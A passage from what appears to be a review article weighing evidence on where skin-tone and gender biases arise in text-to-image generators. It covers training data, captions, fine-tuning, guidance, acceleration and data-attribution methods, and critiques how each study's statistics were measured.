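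Kim and colleagues offer a formal way to divide a skew between two stages. If $Q^w$ is a group's share of the output at guidance weight $w$, $T$ its target share and $w_0$ a reference weight, then

$$Q^{w} - T = \left(Q^{w} - Q^{w_0}\right) + \left(Q^{w_0} - T\right)$$

The first bracket is guidance bias and the second is model bias. The equation always holds, but the share of bias it assigns to each depends on the reference weight, the target and the scale. In the earlier guidance example, 80% of the generated doctors had light skin at a guidance weight of 1, and 99% did at 7.5. With a target of 50%, the model contributes 30 percentage points and guidance 19, so the model looks more important. In log-odds, the model contributes about 30% of the shift and guidance about 70%. Researchers who claim that most of a bias comes from one stage should therefore state how they measured each stage's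 share.

### Does a model's bias follow its training data?

Comparing models with their training data takes much less computation than retraining them, and Girrbach and colleagues did this on the largest scale. They labelled the people in LAION-400M and took social categories such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner" from two published lists. For each category, they found the captions containing the word, kept the images that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They used only categories that appeared at least 100 times, which left 2,261 from one list and 356 from the other.

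The researchers then generated pictures for each category with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, aiming for 100 usable ones per model, and again calculated the share of women. For CLIP, which doesn't generate pictures, they measured whether each category's text vector was closer to images of women or of men.

A straight line fitted to the dataset's figures explained 64% of the variation between categories for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4. For CLIP it explained 57%, 64% or 71%, depending on which photographs represented women and men. The 71% result used photographs from LAION-400M itself. Curved fits explained only one to three percentage points more.

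It is tempting to read this as saying that training data causes 60% to 70% of gender bias, but the statistic measures something else. It is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the model's bias for category $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the value the line predicts and $\bar{y}$ the average. Suppose women make up 20%, 40% and 60% of three occupations in the data, and 5%, 25% and 45% in the output. $R^2$ is then 1, although the generator has removed 15 points from every occupation. The regression is informative about role skew, since it shows whether categories with more women in the data also have more women in the output. It can't detect a default skew that affects all categories equally.

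The unexplained 30% to 40% can also come from noise and mismatched data, so it doesn't measure what the later stages add. With 100 pictures per category, chance alone typically moves a share near 50% by about 5 points, and labelling errors add to this. The regression used LAION-400M, but Stable Diffusion's training images came from LAION-5B. LAION-400M had also already passed through a CLIP filter, so the regression can't separate the effect of the web from that of the filter.

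The same analysis of race was inconclusive because, according to Girrbach and colleagues, too few of the categories' images showed people who weren't white. For example, if 5 of 100 images for a category show dark-skinned people, the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%. Differences between categories could easily be smaller than that range. A regression for skin tone would face the same difficulty, and would first need skin-tone labels for LAION-400M.

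### Matching captions to prompts

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked why Stable Diffusion seemed to amplify gender differences between 62 occupations. For each occupation, they took 500 training images with the job in the caption and generated 500 pictures for each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They defined amplification as

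$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ the percentage in the training images. For engineers, the example that Smith and colleagues cite, $T$ is 25% and $G$ is 10%, so $A$ is 40 − 25 = 15 points.

But on average, 59.5% of the captions indicated the person's gender, while the prompts never did. Captions indicated gender for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. Among engineers whose captions didn't indicate gender, only 10% were women, the same as in the generated pictures, so the apparent amplification disappears for this occupation.

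The researchers repeated the comparison for all occupations with increasingly similar captions and prompts. The figures below are for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| The 500 captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
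| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions used as prompts, only those without gender words | 2.05 |

The 0.68 overstates how faithful the model is, because many of those captions specify the gender. The 2.05 comes from a fairer test and is still small. Paraphrased captions gave similar results, so the model wasn't just reproducing memorised pictures.

The first four rows describe the same generated pictures. Only the training images used for comparison changed, so a user who types "an engineer" still gets about 10% women. The explanation shifts from the network's learning to the difference between how people caption photographs and how they write prompts. Part of that difference is in what the words refer to. For example, captions with "president" often refer to heads of companies or associations, while the generator mostly drew leaders of countries.

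Seshadri and colleagues' averages exclude occupations that leaned male in the training data and female in the output, or the reverse, although the generator clearly departed from its data in these cases. The remaining amplification also depended heavily on the prompt. With the best-matched captions, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Women made up 9.4% of the attorneys generated with the portrait prompt and 65.1% with "A photo of an attorney at work". The researchers also note that they can't separate the contribution of CLIP's text encoder.

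For skin tone, the result is mainly a warning about method. An audit that compares images generated from the prompt "a doctor" with every training image of a doctor could report amplification that comes from uneven captions. The correction is probably not the same size for skin tone as for gender, because captions often mention gender but human annotators rarely mention race or skin. Removing the captions that do might hardly change the comparison. Differences in context, like those for "president", could matter just as much for skin tone as for gender.

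### Changing the skin tones in the training images

Researchers at Runway, which makes image and video generators, ran the most direct experiment on skin tone. In *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023), Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues wrote roughly 89,000 prompts by combining 57 ethnicities and 170 professions with ages, genders, clothes and locations. They generated a picture for each prompt with SDXL, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL itself on these pictures. The captions kept the words for ethnicity and gender in some runs but not in others.

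The team tested the models with 340 prompts that didn't mention ethnicity or gender, generating ten pictures for each prompt. It used the captioning model BLIP-2 to label the skin in every picture as light, medium or dark. It had also used BLIP-2 to sort the training pictures by skin tone, from which it built a balanced set of about 35,600 pictures and smaller sets with only one tone. The table gives the light/medium/dark shares in the output.

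| Training pictures | Ethnicity and gender words | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.81 / 0.02 / 0.18 | 0.91 / 0.01 / 0.08 |
| All 89,000 | Kept | 0.57 / 0.12 / 0.32 | 0.85 / 0.02 / 0.14 |
| All 89,000 | Removed | 0.61 / 0.21 / 0.18 | 0.74 / 0.14 / 0.12 |
| 35,600, balanced | Kept | 0.46 / 0.09 / 0.45 | 0.79 / 0.06 / 0.15 |
| 35,600, balanced | Removed | 0.39 / 0.26 / 0.34 | 0.48 / 0.11 / 0.41 |
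| 11,900, dark only | Removed | 0.13 / 0.06 / 0.81 | – |
| 11,900, medium only | Removed | 0.66 / 0.32 / 0.01 | – |
| 11,900, light only | Removed | 0.82 / 0.12 / 0.06 | – |

(The paper labels both balanced runs of Stable Diffusion 1.5 as having the words removed. One of them matches a result elsewhere in the paper for captions without the words, so the other is presumably the run that kept them.)

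Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the balanced pictures made its mix of skin tones much more even, and fine-tuning it on the dark-only pictures almost reversed the original mix. At 3,000 steps of 32 pictures each, the model processed fewer than 100,000 pictures, counting repeats, while its original training set was drawn from 2.3 billion image-text pairs. The pictures a model trains on last can evidently have a large effect on its default skin tones.

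The paper reports a 150% improvement in fairness for Stable Diffusion 1.5, meaning the ratio of dark to light skin rose from 0.22 to 0.55 with all 89,000 pictures. That is still below the paper's own threshold of 0.8 for a fair result. The balanced set reached 0.85 for dark skin but only 0.66 for medium skin.

The light-only run serves as a control. Its training pictures contained no medium skin according to BLIP-2, but the share of medium skin in the output still rose from 2% to 12%. Up to about 10 points of the increase in medium skin in the other runs could therefore come from fine-tuning on this kind of picture, whatever skin tones the pictures show.

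Keeping the ethnicity and gender words had opposite effects in the two models, with both the full and the balanced set. Keeping them produced more dark skin in Stable Diffusion 1.5, while removing them gave the more balanced result in SDXL. The SDXL result is what the earlier caption examples would suggest, since a model can learn to associate dark skin with a word like "Nigerian" without changing what it generates for "a doctor".

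Stable Diffusion 1.5 doesn't fit this explanation well. It may separate the meanings of words less cleanly, so that training on a picture captioned "a Nigerian doctor" also changes how it depicts doctors in general, but Esposito and colleagues do not establish the cause. They also removed gender words together with ethnicity words. They report one result per setting, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

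### What BLIP-2's errors mean for the result

The team checked BLIP-2 against their own labels for 750 pictures. It was right about gender in 99.9% of them but about skin tone in only 63.4%. If its errors were split evenly between the two wrong tones, each tone would have made up at least 18% of its labels. It labeled only 1% of the original SDXL's pictures as medium, so the errors must be uneven. BLIP-2 may label a lot of medium skin as light, in which case the original models' output was less extreme than the table suggests.

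Errors like these can't easily explain the largest changes. Suppose BLIP-2 calls dark skin dark with probability $h$, and other skin dark with probability $f$. If these probabilities are the same before and after fine-tuning, then

$$\text{measured change} = (h - f) \times \text{true change}$$

A measured rise from 18% to 81% means the true share rose by at least 63 points, since $h - f$ can't exceed 1. Smaller differences, such as 0.12 against 0.14, are much less certain, because fine-tuning could also change the lighting or style of the pictures and therefore BLIP-2's error rates.

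A deeper problem is that BLIP-2 may have responded partly to perceived race, because its question offered the choices "light", "medium" and "black", the last with "dark skin" in brackets. BLIP-2 both sorted the training pictures and scored the output, so any such confusion would affect both steps in the same way and wouldn't show up as a failure.

Results from other studies make this more likely. BLIP-2's labels showed more light skin in images from the original SDXL than in those from Stable Diffusion 1.5, while Wilson and colleagues measured darker skin in SDXL. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), which counted people by race, found that the White share of people in occupation pictures rose from 56.7% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 60.7% in SDXL and 62.0% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. BLIP-2's labels match the race count but not the skin measurements. This comparison is only suggestive because the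 studies used different prompts.

### Whether data can move a skew and whether it caused it

A successful correction shows that the output responds to the data used for the correction. Even with perfect labels, the Runway experiment wouldn't show that the original training images caused the original skew. In the odds example, three stages reduced the share of darker skin from 15% to 6%, and tuning caused most of the drop. Fine-tuning that multiplied the odds of darker skin by 2.8 would restore the 15%, but it would work equally well if the filter or a scorer had caused the whole loss.

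The experiment rules out a general inability to draw dark skin as the reason dark-skinned people are rare in SDXL's default output. SDXL made all the training pictures, including those of dark-skinned people, so it could already draw dark-skinned people when prompted to.

To test the cause, researchers would have to train the generator from the beginning on different mixes of people. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) did this in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, using generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator that takes less compute to train. The racial mix of the generated faces largely matched that of the training faces. Truncation, a setting that improves quality by restricting the random input to its more typical values, made the imbalance worse. Laszkiewicz and colleagues retrained upscalers on UnfairFace, and their results also support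 a causal role for training data.

These experiments leave out most of a modern pipeline. Maluleke and colleagues trained GANs without captions or preference tuning, and they controlled the racial mix of the training data directly. The results show that a skewed dataset is enough to produce a skewed generator, at least for race, but not how much of the skew in a text-to-image generator comes from its dataset.

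A shortage of pictures of dark-skinned people is also unlikely to explain all of the bias. *BiasIG* (2026) found that the models it tested shifted towards White people for advantageous descriptions and towards marginalised groups for disadvantageous ones. The paper points out that if dark-skinned people were merely rare in the training data, a model should under-represent them in every context. It concludes that the data contains social stereotypes as well as unequal numbers of people from different groups.

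The first half of this argument is convincing, but the conclusion about the training data is less so because other stages could produce the same pattern. A preference scorer can rank groups differently for positive and negative prompts, and strong guidance can shift skin tones in images of doctors and prisoners in opposite directions.

Lu similarly attributes the links between braided hair and dark skin, and between cold settings and pale skin, to the models' training. This is plausible, but training includes images, captions and tuning, and Lu's test can't distinguish between these.

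### Newer interventions

Some of the best recent evidence on skin tone concerns acceleration, a stage that most accounts of bias leave out. Developers often replace a slow generator with an accelerated version trained to produce similar pictures in far fewer steps. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared SDXL with three accelerated versions, generating 64 pictures for each of 32 occupation prompts. It used a vision-language model to label perceived skin tone, then calculated the total variation distance between the slow and fast models' skin-tone distributions and subtracted the distance expected by chance.

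| Accelerated version | Adjusted distance in skin tone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 0.111 | 0.072 to 0.152 |
| LCM | 0.038 | 0.008 to 0.069 |
| Lightning | 0.016 | −0.008 to 0.040 |

For Turbo, about 11 in 100 pictures would have to change category to match the slow model. This is probably a real effect. The LCM result is doubtful, although its interval excludes zero. In the researchers' simulations with 64 pictures, intervals of this type excluded zero 56% of the time when there was no difference. The researchers recommend a stricter method for confirming an effect but don't report its results for skin tone.

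The distance also measures only the size of the difference, not whether Turbo made people lighter or darker. Acceleration changes several things at once, since each model ran with its own recommended number of steps and guidance weight. In a separate test on objects, Turbo produced fewer grey objects and more in warm colours. Part of the skin-tone difference could therefore be a general shift in colour rather than a change in the people depicted.

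Prompt experiments isolate a stage more cleanly. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* doesn't measure skin tone, but says that its comparison of original and rewritten prompts would also work for racialised descriptions of appearance. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) does measure skin tone, and finds that changing the prompt to aim for a chosen mix of people shifts the skin tones in the images predictably. Like the fine-tuning results, this shows that the stage can correct a skew, whatever caused it.

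Comparing a preference scorer with the model it started from can help show where a bias arose. Mannering and colleagues found that several scorers developed from CLIP favoured attractive faces, but CLIP itself did not. They conclude that the pattern arises during training on human preferences. A similar comparison using skin lightness could show whether a scorer's response to skin tone comes from preference training or from CLIP.

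### Tracing a skew inside the network

Other researchers look for the parts of a trained model that carry a bias. *LightFair* (2025) measured bias in the text encoder's vectors and in the vectors of the finished pictures. The second value was larger, so the paper concludes that the text encoder introduces bias and the diffusion network amplifies it. This is weak evidence of amplification, because distances between texts and distances between pictures don't necessarily share a scale. The paper's stronger result is that replacing the text encoder with a corrected one reduced the bias in the pictures, which shows that the encoder can influence the outcome.

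*FairFlow* (2026) uses a method called causal tracing on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. The program runs the model on two prompts that describe the same occupation but differ in one demographic attribute, starting from the same noise. It then repeats the first run, but at one layer it substitutes what that layer computed for the picture in the second run. The substitution covers only some of the early sampling steps. The score for layer $l$ is

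$$C(l) = 1 - \text{LPIPS}\left(x_l^{(s \leftarrow t)},\, x^{(t)}\right)$$

where $x^{(t)}$ is the picture from the second run, $x_l^{(s \leftarrow t)}$ the picture after the substitution, and LPIPS a measure of how different two pictures look. A high score means that changing this one layer was enough to produce something close to the second picture.

This intervention locates the layers through which a demographic attribute reaches the picture, so it answers a different question from the ones about filters and captions. It doesn't show whether the network learned the underlying association from images, captions or preference tuning, because the same layers might carry it in each case. LPIPS also compares whole pictures, so a high score can reflect clothes or background as well as the person.

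### Attribution to individual training images

Data attribution methods work at a finer level and estimate how much each training image influenced a model. The most direct method, leave-one-out, removes one contributor's data, retrains the model and measures what changed. Retraining a large model for every contributor isn't practical, so *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes several approximations that need less computation.

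*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) develops one of these for diffusion models. Influence functions estimate what would happen if an example counted for slightly less in training. For a measurement $m$ of the model, the effect of removing example $x_j$ from $N$ examples is approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla_\theta m^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(x_j)$$

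Here $\ell(x_j)$ is the training loss on the example, and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the total loss curves as the network's parameters $\theta$ change. Calculating and inverting $H$ exactly takes too much computation for a large network, so the method approximates it.

In principle, $m$ could be the average skin lightness of a thousand generated doctors. Adding up the influence of all training images with captions like "a doctor" would then estimate how much those images affect the default. None of these methods appears to have been used this way. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, tests its method on small collections of objects and celebrity faces. It scores training examples by how similar their patches are to the generated picture, without using the model, so it couldn't detect a skew that the network or sampler added.

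Even a good influence estimate is accurate only for small changes to a dataset, and replacing half the people in it is a large change. The estimate also treats the text encoder, the preference scorer and the sampler as fixed. To estimate the effect of a filter, researchers would need the images it removed, which developers don't always keep. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) warns that attribution scores alone don't establish copying or a right to payment, and recommends considering them alongside independent evidence. The same caution would apply to claims about bias.

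### The evidence for each stage

In the table, "intervention" means that researchers changed the stage or its input and measured the result. "Correlation" means that they compared existing data or models without changing them.

| Stage | Skin tone | Race, ethnicity or gender |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Intervention: fine-tuning on chosen tones (Esposito and colleagues) | Correlation: gender in LAION-400M and in models (Girrbach and colleagues). Intervention: GANs trained on set racial mixes (Maluleke and colleagues) |
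| CLIP filtering | None | Intervention on the dataset only: pass rates by race and gender (Hong and colleagues) |
| Captions | Intervention: ethnicity and gender words kept or removed (Esposito and colleagues) | Correlation with matched captions: gender (Seshadri and colleagues) |
| Aesthetic filtering | Intervention on the scorer's input only: recoloured skin (Xu) | Correlation: identity words in captions (Taylor and colleagues) |
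| Preference tuning and selection | Intervention: simulated best-of-4 selection (Xu) | Intervention: race or ethnicity (Abdel Magid and colleagues; Mannering and colleagues; Cai and colleagues) |
| Text encoder | None | Intervention: corrected encoder (*LightFair*) |
| Prompt wording and rewriting | Intervention: dialect (Williams and colleagues) and target-based prompts (*Who Defines Fairness?*) | Intervention: system prompts and ethnicity (Park and colleagues) |
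| Sampling | None | Intervention: race and gender (Kim and colleagues); gender (Roos and colleagues) |
| Acceleration | Intervention: slow model replaced by a fast one (Yin and colleagues) | Intervention: gender, in the same study |
| The generator's own autoencoder | None; Smith and colleagues argue for an effect without measuring it | None |
| Upscaling | Intervention, with skin tone judged by eye (Laszkiewicz and colleagues) | Intervention: race, in the same study |
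| Editing | Intervention: portraits rated before and after editing (*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*) | Intervention: perceived race, in the same study |
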